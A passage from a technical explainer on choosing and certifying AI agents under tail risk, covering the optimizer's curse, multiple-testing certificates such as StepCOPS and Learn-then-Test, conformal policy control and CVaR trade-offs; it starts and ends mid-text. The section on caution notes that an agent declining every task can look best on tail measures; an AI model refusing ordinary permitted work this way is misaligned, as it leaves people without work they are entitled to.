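For copies of A, this makes the reported CVaR more misleading but doesn't make the ranking worse, since the average and the CVaR rank them identically. When ordinary returns vary, the ranking also becomes noisier, because a tail measure uses only 1% of the data.

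Tail estimates also tend to make a candidate look better than it is. Policy B's estimated CVaR is too high in the 61% of 1,000-run tests that contain no failure, and a candidate is most likely to win on those tests.

#### Bias and regret

A wrong estimate is not the same as a wrong choice. In an analysis of website experiments and similar trials, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities. Suppose the winner measures 95, its true average is 88, and the best candidate's true average is 90:

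- The estimate is 7 above the winner's own true average.
- It is 5 above the best candidate's true average.
- The regret, meaning what the decision-maker loses by not choosing the best candidate, is 2.

The regret equals the first figure minus the second. With 20 identical candidates, it is zero because every choice is equally good, and the only problem is the false claim about the winner.

In Berman and colleagues' simulations, choosing the option with the highest measured average limited regret best. No single correction to that option's estimated average was best in every case. Cross-fitting, which chooses on part of the data, estimates on the rest, and then swaps the parts, had the least bias when the options were nearly equal. The uncorrected estimate was best when the options differed widely. These simulations concern averages, so the results may not carry over to rare failures.

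Another remedy is to shrink every estimate toward the group's average. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one published a year later both did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. For the 20 candidates that fail 1% of the time, the evaluator would see about 40 failures in 4,000 runs, spread no more unevenly than chance would explain. The analysis would therefore estimate the winner's failure probability at close to 1%, despite its clean record. But the estimate depends on a model of how candidates vary, and shrinkage can hide the difference if one candidate is much safer or more dangerous than the rest.

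### Testing the winner or testing everyone

An evaluator can instead pick a winner on the selection split and test only that candidate on the certification split. Any luck that helped it win has no effect on its results on the new scenarios, so the single-candidate calculation applies. Showing a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

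Alternatively, the evaluator can make the certificate strict enough to cover every candidate at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each test may be wrong only 0.25% of the time, which takes 597 clean runs per candidate, or 11,940 in total. The evaluator can then choose any candidate that passed, for any reason. The correction also works when all candidates face the same scenarios, because it doesn't require their results to be independent.

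The number of runs needed per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates. With ten times as many candidates, each would need 826 clean runs instead of 597, but the total number of runs would be about 14 times as large.

Testing only the winner looks far cheaper, but the evaluator still has to find a good winner. Suppose one candidate fails in 0.1% of runs and the other 19 in 1%:

| Plan | Total runs | Chance of choosing the good candidate | Chance of certifying it |
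|---|---|---|---|
| 200 selection runs each, then 299 for the winner | 4,299 | 29% | 22% |
| 582 selection runs each, then 299 for the winner | 11,939 | 85% | 63% |
| 597 runs each with Bonferroni | 11,940 | – | 55% |

With 200 selection runs each, two or three of the bad candidates usually have clean records too, so the tie-break often picks one of them instead of the good one. With equal budgets, choosing first does somewhat better than Bonferroni in this case. If several candidates were good, Bonferroni would improve, because any of them could pass.

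Testing only the winner limits the evaluator to one attempt at certification. If the winner fails, the evaluator can't test the runner-up at the same 5% level, because the chance of a false certificate would rise to nearly 10%. An evaluator who wants a second attempt should plan for it by testing each candidate at the 2.5% level, which raises the requirement to 368 clean runs.

#### Errors that fresh data can't fix

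Fresh scenarios remove the effect of luck, but they don't correct a consistent error in the evaluation itself. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied policies evaluated by predicting what would have happened under them, not by trying them. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could raise employment above the level under random assignment, yet the standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%.

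Splitting the data doesn't remove this error. Two prediction models trained on separate data can make the same mistakes, and a policy that exploits those mistakes then scores well under both. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the winner on held-out scenarios and recording the real outcome.

### Exact COPS

So far the evaluator has set a limit on failures and asked which candidates meet it. They may instead want the highest score that each candidate can be trusted to reach in nearly every run. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, a preprint, give two ways to do this for the lower quantile, the score below which only a fraction α of runs falls. They call the simpler one exact COPS, short for conformal off-policy selection. With K candidates, it works as follows:

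1. Fix the candidates, the scoring rule, α and δ before looking at any results.
2. Run every candidate on the same n fresh scenarios, and sort each candidate's scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest rank r for which K × P(Binomial(n, α) < r) ≤ δ.
4. Take each candidate's r-th lowest score as its floor.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest floor.

Binomial(n, α) is the number of times an event with probability α happens in n independent tries. A candidate's floor is too high only if fewer than r of its n runs scored at or below its true quantile. Each run scores that low with probability at least α, so step 3 keeps the chance that the floor is too high below δ/K. Summed over the K candidates, the chance that any floor is too high is at most δ, so the guarantee covers whichever candidate the evaluator chooses.

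With too few runs, even r = 1 doesn't satisfy step 3. For 20 candidates and a tail level of 1%, this happens when each candidate has fewer than 597 runs, the same number as in the Bonferroni example. Shihab and colleagues then use the lowest possible score as the floor, or give no floor if the scale has no minimum. Using the worst observed score instead would be wrong, because a short test may have missed the bad runs.

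### StepCOPS

Exact COPS has to protect the floors of all K candidates, although the evaluator will deploy only one. StepCOPS uses one set of scenarios to guess a floor for each candidate and another to check the guesses:

1. **Propose.** Run every candidate on a proposal split and set a floor c for each. Any method of setting it is allowed.
2. **Count.** Run every candidate on n fresh scenarios in a certification split, and count the runs X that score below c.
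3. **Test.** Calculate the p-value P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ X) for each candidate. This is the largest chance of seeing so few low scores if the floor were too high.
4. **Apply Holm's procedure.** Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and certify all the candidates before it.
5. **Choose or abstain.** Deploy the certified candidate with the highest floor. Deploy nothing if no candidate passed, or if the highest certified floor is below a minimum that the evaluator set in advance.

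With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified floor is at or below its candidate's true quantile. This includes the chosen candidate's floor, because the candidate is chosen from the certified group. The guarantee holds even if candidates tend to fail on the same scenarios, but the scenarios must be independent draws from the same distribution.

Holm's procedure (1979) allows looser limits than Bonferroni after the first test but is still safe. Suppose that m of the K proposed floors are too high. When the procedure reaches the first of these m, it has certified at most K − m candidates, so the limit is at most δ/m. Each of the m floors has at most a δ/m chance of a p-value that small, so the chance of certifying any of them is at most δ.

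#### An example with three candidates

Take three invented agents, D, E and F, that each score between 0 and 100 on every run. The evaluator wants a floor that at most 1% of runs fall below, with 95% confidence. After a proposal split, they set floors of 60, 70 and 80. They then run each agent on 600 fresh scenarios:

| Agent | Proposed floor | Runs below the floor | p-value | Holm's limit | Result |
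|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Certified |
| E | 70 | 1 | 0.0170 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Certified |
| F | 80 | 2 | 0.0611 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | Not certified |

StepCOPS selects E with a floor of 70. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would be 0.0167 for all three, so E would narrowly miss it and D would be selected with a floor of 60.

Exact COPS would also choose differently. With 600 runs and three candidates, r is 1, so each agent's floor is its lowest score. If those scores are 62 for D, 41 for E and 35 for F, exact COPS picks D. One bad run lowers E's floor to 41, even though its other 599 runs scored at least 70.

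F may well be the best of the three. Only two of its 600 runs (0.33%) scored below 80, but if the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer, slightly above the 5% that a 95% certificate allows. Lowering F's floor to 75 at this point would require a new certification split. If the operator had required a floor of at least 75 from the start, StepCOPS would have abstained.

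#### How high to set the proposed floors

A floor at the candidate's estimated 1% quantile would usually fail the test, because about 1% of the fresh runs would fall below it. The evaluator has to propose a lower floor to allow for random variation. In their experiments, Shihab and colleagues used a tail level of 10% and proposed as the floor the score below which 7.5% of the proposal runs fell.

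Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, apply similar reasoning to the policy itself by looking for policies that balance the expected improvement over the current one against the chance that a later test will confirm it. The policy most likely to pass that test makes a small, reliable improvement. An evaluator choosing one candidate to certify faces the same trade-off, and may do better with a clear second-best than with a leader whose few test runs varied widely.

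### The study of 24 language-model configurations

Shihab and colleagues tested StepCOPS on 24 candidates. They combined six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters with two system prompts, one neutral and one stressing safety, and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The test prompts came from 11 public benchmarks on safety, toxicity, truthfulness, factual accuracy, and whether a model refuses the right requests. Three other language models scored each answer from 0 to 100.

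Qwen2.5-7B with the neutral prompt and the more random setting had the highest average score, 82.4, but ranked only 18th by its 10% quantile, 49.6. StepCOPS usually chose Llama-3.1-8B with the safety prompt and the less random setting. This candidate ranked sixth by average, at 78.6, and second by 10% quantile, at 65.1. Over all 24 candidates, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.38, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.66.

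The researchers repeated the whole selection 500 times. In each trial they used 4,000 prompts to propose floors and 2,500 to certify them. They approximated each candidate's true quantile with a separate set of 30,000 prompts:

| Selection rule | Average score of the choice | 10% quantile of the choice | Reported floor | Trials where the chosen floor was valid | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
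| Highest average | 82.4 | 49.6 | None | – | 0% |
| Highest measured quantile | 79.1 | 60.7 | 62.6 | No guarantee | 0% |
| Exact COPS | 78.0 | 63.6 | 60.9 | 96.0% | 0% |
| Proposed floors with Bonferroni | 78.1 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 97.0% | 5.6% |
| StepCOPS | 78.6 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 96.4% | 2.4% |

The second row shows the optimizer's curse. Choosing the candidate with the highest measured quantile gave an average reported value of 62.6, but the chosen candidates' true quantiles averaged only 60.7. The overestimate is modest because a 10% tail contains hundreds of runs.

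Compared with Bonferroni on the same proposals, Holm's procedure raised the number of certified candidates from 7.4 to 10.8 per trial and the highest certified floor by 1.5 points. Shihab and colleagues give an example where this changes the choice. Bonferroni's p-value limit for 24 candidates is 0.05/24 = 0.0021, and nine candidates met it. The tenth, the Llama model, had 209 of its 2,500 scores below its proposed floor, for a p-value of 0.0029. Holm's limit for the tenth candidate is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so the Llama model passed, and it had the highest floor of the ten.

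The size of the certification split made a large difference:

| Certification runs per candidate | Average certified floor | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55.1 | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 8.6% |
| 2,500 | 62.4 | 2.4% |
| 5,000 | 63.6 | 1.0% |

More ambitious proposals also made abstention more common. Proposing the 9% quantile instead of the 7.5% quantile raised the average floor by only 0.6 points but increased abstention from 2.4% to 12.6%.

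#### Problems with the reported figures

Some of these results don't fit the design the preprint describes. With 4,000 independent proposal runs, the measured 7.5% quantile should almost never exceed the true 10% quantile, because the two are about six standard errors apart. Nearly every proposed floor should therefore be valid before any test, and StepCOPS's floors should be valid in close to 100% of trials, rather than the reported 96.4%. By the same calculation, about 21 of the 24 candidates should pass even the Bonferroni test, rather than the reported 7.4. Either the trials differed from the description or some of the figures are wrong.

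The table's figures for choosing by average are also identical to those of the top-ranked candidate, although that rule's most common choice accounted for only 73% of trials. The figures probably describe that choice instead of an average over all trials. The guarantee is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on the experiment, but the reported gains over other methods need confirmation.

#### What it would take for rarer failures

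A 10% tail also covers far more runs than a rare catastrophe would. With 24 candidates and a tail level of 0.1%, a candidate would need 6,171 certification runs with no score below its floor to pass the first step. Like any quantile, the floor doesn't reflect how bad the runs below it are. To control rare failures, the evaluator could define them in advance and use the same tests with a limit on the failure probability.

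The scores came from automatic judges, so the certificate covers those scores and not actual harm.

### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Learn then Test*, present a general method for choosing a system's settings with a guarantee on risk. For each setting, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds a limit, such as a 1% failure probability. The evaluator controls the family-wise error rate across these tests and can use any setting for which the hypothesis is rejected. StepCOPS draws on this work but looks for the highest floor it can certify, rather than checking candidates against a limit fixed in advance.

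The multiple-testing procedure can be Bonferroni or Holm. If the evaluator has a good idea beforehand of which candidates are safest, fixed-sequence testing can be much cheaper:

1. Put the candidates in order without looking at the certification split, usually from safest to riskiest.
2. Test the first candidate at the full error level δ.
3. If it passes, test the next one at the same level. Stop at the first candidate that doesn't pass.
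4. Choose any of the candidates that passed, for example the most useful.

The procedure doesn't need to divide δ by the number of candidates. It can certify an unsafe candidate only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Later false certificates don't add to the probability of error, because they can occur only after that first one.

Suppose an agent asks a person for approval whenever its confidence is below some threshold, and the developer wants to choose among 20 candidate thresholds. The agent asks more often at higher thresholds, which should make it safer, so the developer tests from the highest threshold down. Each threshold needs 299 runs without a failure to show a failure probability below 1%, compared with 597 under Bonferroni. If the first seven pass and the eighth doesn't, the developer can deploy the seventh, which interrupts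 people least among those that passed.

One unlucky result can end the procedure. A first version that fails only 0.1% of the time still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, and then nothing is certified. The preprint version, *Learn then Test* (2021), reduces this risk by allowing several starting points in the order. Each starting point gets an equal share of δ, so using two would require 368 runs without a failure for each candidate.

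Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one can make the test less likely to certify a good agent. Unrelated agents from different vendors are harder to order than thresholds. The evaluator could rank them by their results on the selection split, since the certification split is still unseen. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* describes a related method for handling several goals at once, which first finds the settings with the best trade-offs and then tests only those.

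#### An application to agents

*When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed-sequence testing to agents that carry out long planning tasks. An agent's prompt grows as the agent collects records of failed attempts, and each record costs money to process. Summarising or deleting old records might save money, but it might also remove something the agent needs. In one task, summarising a set of failed checks at step 15 made the agent fail in all five repeats. Summarising the same checks at step 27 did no harm and saved 1,908 tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

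The candidates are rules for when to summarise or delete the agent's history. Each has to pass two tests on a separate set of tasks: it may reduce the agent's success in at most 20% of tasks and fail to save anything in at most 20%. The researchers test the rules in a fixed order, stop at the first failure, and keep the full history if no rule passes. The chosen rule meets both limits with 95% confidence.

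The certification for Qwen3-8B used 58 tasks, so a rule could do harm in up to five of them and still pass. On 40 further tasks, the certified rule did harm in 2.5%, compared with 37.5% for always summarising. A similar learned rule without a certificate did just as little harm and saved slightly more, so the certificate gave evidence about the rule beforehand but didn't lead to a visibly better one. A 20% limit is far too loose for serious failures.

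Chen and colleagues count whole tasks rather than individual edits because edits in the same task affect one another. Their guarantee holds on average across tasks, so any particular edit may still be unsafe.

### Conformal policy control

The certificates so far allow a small chance, δ, that the procedure picks a candidate whose risk is over the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the expected risk, averaged over the candidates the procedure might pick.

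They start with a policy that is known to be safe enough and a more ambitious one that nobody has deployed. Choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe would favour those whose risk the data happen to understate. Their method creates a range of blends between the two policies and searches them in order:

1. Set a cap β on how much more likely the blend may be to take an action than the safe policy. The blend takes each action with probability proportional to the smaller of the ambitious policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability.
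2. Estimate the blend's risk from the safe policy's past runs. Each run gets a weight according to how likely the blend would have been to take the same action. Add an imaginary run with the worst possible loss as a precaution.
3. Start with a low cap and raise it in steps until the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Deploy the last blend before that point.

Suppose the safe policy takes some action 1% of the time and the ambitious one takes it 30% of the time. With β = 5, the blend caps that action's probability at 5%, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

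Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most the chosen limit plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one past run were replaced. This result holds on average over the possible sets of past runs, so the blend from one particular set could still have an expected loss above the limit.

#### Average risk and high confidence

Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. For example, a selection procedure might choose a perfect agent 90% of the time and an agent that fails in 10% of runs the other 10% of the time. The selected agent's expected failure probability is 1%, so the procedure meets a 1% limit in expectation. But it doesn't meet that limit with 95% confidence, because 10% of its selections exceed it.

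A procedure can meet a 1% limit on failure probability with 95% confidence and still have an expected failure probability of 5.95%. This happens if 95% of its runs produce an agent with a 1% failure probability and the other 5% produce an agent that always fails.

Certifying a limit in expectation usually takes less data than certifying it with high confidence. When past runs need no weights, 99 clean runs plus the imaginary failure give an estimated risk of 1/100. High-confidence certification at the same 1% limit takes 299 clean runs. In an experiment with medical questions, Prinster and colleagues found that a related method kept more true statements than Learn-then-Test while holding the share of false ones to the target.

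A company that deploys thousands of separately selected agents may care mainly about their average risk. An evaluator selecting a single agent that could cause a catastrophe has more reason to want high confidence in that choice, and could also require a limit on expected risk.

The method needs the probability that each policy will take each action, so it won't work with most closed products. It also needs a policy that is already safe enough, and past runs that cover what the new policy might do. The experiments used loose limits. In one, a model proposed changes to artificial sequences that imitate biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals broke the rules of the task, and the method improved the results at limits above 60%. This is useful for avoiding wasted experiments, but it provides little evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand runs.

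### The luck of the sample as part of the risk

A selection procedure can have a worse tail than the candidates, even if it always chooses a good one. In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) argue that the risk of a selection procedure should include random variation in the sample used to make the choice, as well as what happens after deployment.

A retailer that bases its orders on last year's sales will order too little if last year was unusually slow, and will then run out of stock even in a week of normal demand.

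Besbes and Rieger give an example with two actions, rewritten here as returns. Action 0 always returns −1. Action 1 returns 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 with probability 1/4. The decision-maker cares about CVaR for the worst half of outcomes:

- For action 0, it is −1.
- For action 1, the worst half contains all the −2s and an equal share of zeros, which average −1.

So the two actions are equally good by this measure. Now suppose the decision-maker looks at one past result of action 1. If it was −2, they choose action 0, and otherwise they choose action 1. They therefore choose action 0 a quarter of the time. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the returns are:

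| Return | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose action 1, then a good outcome: 3/4 × 3/4 | 9/16 |
| −1 | Choose action 0 | 4/16 |
| −2 | Choose action 1, then a bad outcome: 3/4 × 1/4 | 3/16 |

The worst half (8/16 of the total) contains all the −2s, all the −1s and enough zeros to make up the last 1/16, so its average is (3 × (−2) + 4 × (−1) + 0)/8 = −1.25. The procedure's CVaR is 0.25 worse than that of either action, even though every choice was optimal.

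Besbes and Rieger call this difference the sample-risk premium. It arises because the pooled results have a single worst half. When each action is judged separately, action 1's worst half is partly zeros. In the pool, action 0's returns of −1 replace most of those zeros. Plain averages produce no premium, because the average over all repetitions equals the average of the chosen actions' averages.

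The premium is different from the optimizer's curse, which makes an estimate too optimistic. Both CVaRs in the two-action calculation are true values, not estimates. Testing the winner on fresh scenarios would correct an optimistic estimate but wouldn't remove the premium.

#### When the premium matters

Besbes and Rieger split a procedure's total regret into the premium and the average shortfall of the chosen actions compared with the best one. In their numerical examples, the premium accounted for about 74% to 97% of the total. More data reduces both parts, but in an inventory problem the premium shrank more slowly, so its share rose from 76% with 110 past observations to 95% with 1,630.

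These examples involve choosing a number, such as an order quantity, which changes a little with every new sample. An evaluator instead chooses among a handful of frozen agents. If one agent is clearly best, the evaluator will select it almost every time given a large enough test, and the premium disappears because the choice no longer varies. If two agents are tied but have different kinds of bad outcomes, the choice keeps varying and the premium can remain however large the test is.

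Whether to count the risk of a misleading test depends on how often the evaluator will use the selection procedure. If they choose only once, users will experience only the chosen agent's tail. A company that selects a new agent every month, or a separate one for each of a thousand customers, will see the pooled results of many selections. Its worst runs will come disproportionately from selections where the test was misleading, so it should estimate its tail risk by repeating the whole procedure, including the test and the choice, and not just by rerunning the latest winner.

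## Weighing average performance against the worst outcomes

Even with precise results for two agents, an evaluator may not know which to deploy if one has the higher average return and the other does better in its worst runs. Policy A averages 89.5 and policy B 83.96, but the worst 1% of runs average −950 for A and −19.25 for B. The evaluator has to decide how much average return to give up for better results in the worst runs.

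### Selection rules

Let M be a candidate's mean return and T its tail measure, here CVaR. The evaluator could:

- choose the highest T
- choose the highest M among the candidates with T ≥ b, where b is a floor set in advance, and deploy nothing if no candidate reaches it
- choose the highest (1 − λ) × M + λ × T, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1
- draw up the Pareto frontier, by removing every candidate that another one beats on M or T and at least equals on the other, and then use judgement to pick from the rest

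At a tail level of 1%, B has the highest T. With a floor, the evaluator chooses A if b is −950 or lower, B if b is above −950 but no higher than −19.25, and neither if b is above −19.25. Both policies are on the Pareto frontier, so the Pareto method doesn't decide between them.

The weighted sum switches from A to B at a surprisingly small λ. A leads by 5.54 on the mean and B leads by 930.75 on the tail, so they tie when:

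- λ = 5.54 / (5.54 + 930.75) = 0.6%

Weighting the mean and CVaR equally is close to ranking by the tail alone, because the worst runs already count in the mean and CVaR counts them again with 1/α times the weight. With α = 1% and λ = 50%, a run in the worst 1% counts 101 times as much as a run outside it, compared with 1.6 times as much at the switch from A to B.

Adding policy C, which fails as rarely as B but scores −15,000 when it does, shows how much the tail level matters:

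| | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates on the Pareto frontier | B and C | A, B and C |
| Weights λ that select C | Below 1.3% | Below 0.05% |
| Weights λ that select A | None | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Weights λ that select B | Above 1.3% | Above 0.5% |
| Floors b that select C | Up to −655 | Up to −7,450 |
| Floors b that select A | None | −7,450 to −2,000 |
| Floors b that select B | −655 to −19.25 | −2,000 to −957.5 |
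| Floors b that select nobody | Above −19.25 | Above −957.5 |

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fourth agent has a mean of 86 and a worst-1% CVaR of −300. It is on the frontier because C has a worse tail and B has a lower mean, but at every λ at least one of B and C has a higher weighted sum. An evaluator with a CVaR floor of −400 would choose the fourth agent.

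A floor has the opposite weakness. A floor of −400 excludes a candidate at −401 however high its mean, although a test could rarely distinguish −401 from −399. But the certificates in the previous section can check this kind of limit.

### Pricing failures into the average

An economist might object that the evaluator needs none of these rules. If a failure does more harm than its score reflects, then the score is wrong, and the evaluator should correct it and rank by the mean as before. Let F be the cost of a failure. A and B have equal means when:

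- 99.5 − 0.005 × F = 84.96 − 0.0005 × F

This gives F ≈ 3,232. If failures cost more than that, B wins on the mean and nobody needs to mention tails.

This objection has considerable force. Using a weighted sum of mean and CVaR is largely equivalent to raising the penalty for failure. At the λ where A and B tie, the worst runs count 1.6 times as much as the others, which is about the same as raising the penalty from 2,000 to 3,232. A floor is a stranger kind of penalty, because no amount of extra return makes up for missing it and beating it brings no benefit. Someone who sets a penalty for failures at least has to state the trade-off openly.

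Uncertainty about the cost of a failure doesn't by itself defeat the objection, because the operator can use the expected cost. But suppose a failure has a 90% chance of costing 1,000 and a 10% chance of costing much more. If the higher cost is 5,000, the expected cost is 1,400 and A has the higher mean. If it is 50,000, the expected cost is 5,900 and B has the higher mean. The choice then depends on the figure that the operator knows least about. A limit on the failure probability avoids the need for that figure, although somebody still has to decide how low the limit should be. If all plausible costs lie on the same side of 3,232, where the two means are equal, the uncertainty doesn't affect which agent has the higher mean.

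Another reply is that some losses can't be recovered. Suppose the first failure ends the deployment, perhaps because a regulator withdraws permission. Over a planned 1,000 runs, A then earns about 17,800 on average and B about 66,100. A earns more per run, but it has an even chance of failing within its first 140 runs or so. We could add the lost future income to the cost of a failure, but that cost would then depend on how much of the deployment was left. The accounting is harder still when the harm falls on somebody else, because a patient whom an agent injures gets nothing from the time it saved for other patients.

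The third reply is the earlier point that a penalty for failures has no effect when the test produces none. This is a good reason to distrust the measured mean, but not to prefer CVaR, which has the same problem. Without failures, the measured CVaR is 100 for A and 85 for B, so A still ranks first. An upper confidence limit on the failure probability does help, and after 200 runs of each agent without a failure, it is 1.5% for both. An evaluator who requires a limit of at most 0.5% would deploy neither yet, while one who ranks by measured means would deploy A.

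Pricing therefore works well for failures that are common enough to measure, have known costs and don't put the operator out of business, such as late deliveries. For other failures, the evaluator can first set a limit, then rank the candidates that meet it by average performance, counting failures at the best available prices.

### When caution goes too far

An agent that declines every task returns 0 in every run, so its worst-1% CVaR is 0, which is better than B's −19.25. An evaluator who picks the agent with the best tail would therefore deploy one that does nothing. If the CVaR must be at least −20, both agents qualify and B wins with a much higher mean. Raising the floor to −10 leaves only the idle agent. It helps to give undone tasks a score that reflects the loss they cause. If that score is −30, the idle agent's CVaR is −30 and B has the better tail.

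Rejecting a useful agent can also lead to more failures. Suppose staff now make a serious mistake in 1% of cases, and an agent would make the same mistake in 0.5%. An operator who rejects the agent ends up with twice as many of these mistakes. An operator who sets a floor without looking at the current process can easily reject such an agent.

An agent can be unsafe even if it accomplishes very little. In the PointPush1 task from Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, a simulated robot must push an object to a goal. Agents trained with SAC-Lagrangian, a standard method, had an average return of about zero, so they achieved practically nothing. Their average safety cost was 8, well within the budget of 25, but the average for their worst tenth of runs was 76.

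### What a better tail costs in return

To find out when a better tail is available at all, Tetteh and Fleming trained agents on four navigation tasks with many hazards and four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to move without exceeding a speed limit. They called an agent tail-safe if the cost of its worst tenth of runs averaged no more than 25. They compared SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit average cost, with their own method, OQ-SAC, which penalises actions with a high predicted tail cost. These are some of the results:

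| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,146 | 548 | 581 |
| Hopper (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Hopper | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |
| PointButton1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 | 71 | 242 |
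| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

On HalfCheetah, the safe agents earned about 9% less return than PPO-Lagrangian and had no violations. On Hopper, they had the highest return. But on the navigation tasks, no method met the tail limit or had an average return above 8.

In the last row, Tetteh and Fleming report that the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was 10.2 times the overall average. Costs can't be negative, so the true ratio can't exceed 10, and the extra 0.2 must come from rounding. A ratio this close to the maximum means that nearly all of the cost fell in those runs.

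They also tried tightening the constraint in four ways, over 38 training runs on two navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, where the best standard methods had returns of about 25, stricter settings drove the return towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. The developer would have given up the average return without gaining any safety.

Tetteh and Fleming argue that an agent can control its tail risk only if it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and productive. They ran selected OQ-SAC agents 200 times each. Every run on HalfCheetah stayed within budget, as did 99.5% of runs on Walker2d, another locomotion task, and returns were high on both. On PointButton1, only 7% of runs stayed within budget. An evaluator can make the same check by plotting each run's return against its cost, which shows whether a candidate's good average comes from safe runs or dangerous ones.

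The number of hazards may matter too. In PointGoal1, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 with one, four and eight hazards, while its worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, the return dropped to 6.8 and the cost rose to 397. These figures come from one training run per setting, and the result for two hazards didn't fit the pattern. The methods succeeded only on locomotion tasks, so something else about navigation could explain the difference. None of the methods achieved safe navigation, but this doesn't prove that it is impossible.

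### Heuristics written by language models

Two preprints measure the trade-off in programs instead of trained controllers. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write heuristics, or rule-of-thumb programs, for allocating computing resources. Their framework, TAILOR, runs each new heuristic and the existing one on the same workloads and calculates D = new return − old return. It then uses the CVaR of D to guide the search, so the tail contains the workloads where replacing the existing heuristic does the most harm.

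In one case study, requests for an AI model arrive one at a time, and the heuristic accepts or rejects each for a batch with limited room. It doesn't know how many more requests will come. The existing rule is first come, first served. Karimi and colleagues ran five searches for each of several goals, using Claude Opus 5, and tested the results on later days of real traffic:

| Goal of the search | Average gain over the existing rule | Request streams with a worse result | Average gain, worst 5% |
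|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Average gain, with hard cases added | 39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| 5% quantile of the gain | 12.3% | 0.2% | +4.1% |
| 1% quantile of the gain | 8.7% | Under 0.01% | +4.6% |
| CVaR of the gain, worst 5% | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | +6.0% |
| None (a heuristic designed by people) | 6.2% | 0% | +2.4% |

Searching by CVaR instead of the average gave up more than half of the average gain but almost eliminated the bad results. The heuristics with the best averages turned down low-value requests to save room for better ones. This worked on long streams, but on short ones the better requests never came and the batch went out partly empty. The CVaR heuristics limited how long they waited. Adding hard cases to the search didn't fix the problem, because a heuristic could still offset poor results on them with good results elsewhere.

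In two other case studies, the CVaR search did better than the search by average both on average and on the worst 5%. When the task was to pack virtual machines onto servers, the average gain was 14% larger, and the gain on the worst 5% rose from 3.9% to 4.9%. When the task was to choose server locations, the average gain rose from 4.7% to 7.8%, and a 0.65% loss on the worst 5% became a 0.57% gain.

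#### A strict test for replacing an agent

If the CVaR of D is above zero, the new heuristic must also have the better average, because the average of all the differences is at least as high as the average of the worst ones. It must have the better tail as well. The new return is the old return plus D, and CVaR is coherent, so:

- CVaR(new) ≥ CVaR(old) + CVaR(D)

Karimi and colleagues apply this to the shortfall from the best possible result. The shortfall therefore has a better tail too, even though nobody has calculated the best possible result.

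The test is sufficient but far from necessary. Suppose an operator uses A and considers switching to B, which fails only on scenarios where A also fails. B scores 15 less than A in 99.5% of runs, so the worst 1% of differences average −15 and B doesn't pass, despite its much better tail. Switching from B to A also fails the test, with a CVaR of about −931, so an operator who relied on the test would keep whichever agent was already in use. The test suits an operator who wants a replacement that hardly ever does worse, but it is too strict for one who would accept many small losses to avoid a disaster.

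Karimi and colleagues then tested each final heuristic on about 28,000 fresh workloads. They had run 35 searches across seven problems, and they certified a positive CVaR of D with 99% confidence in 24 of them. None of the five searches on one packing problem passed. They had ruled out an eighth problem beforehand because the existing rule was already optimal on at least 35.5% of workloads. No replacement can improve on those workloads, so the average gain over the worst 5% can't be positive.

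The certificate requires an upper bound on how much worse the new heuristic could do, and the researchers had to work out that bound by hand. It also covers only the measured score. Many of the heuristics for choosing server locations exceeded their time limit on new workloads, and the score didn't include those failures.

#### CVaR without a baseline

Cui and Niu (2026), in *CVaR-RMD*, used GPT-4o to write heuristics for packing bins, planning delivery routes and scheduling factory jobs. They ranked programs by CVaR for the worst tenth of runs and used the average only to break ties. For comparison, they repeated the search with other rankings and the same budget, 15 times for each task. The scores are losses, so lower is better:

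| Ranking used in the search | Average loss | Average loss, worst tenth | Largest loss | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.47 | 10.03 | 15.72 | 2.3% |
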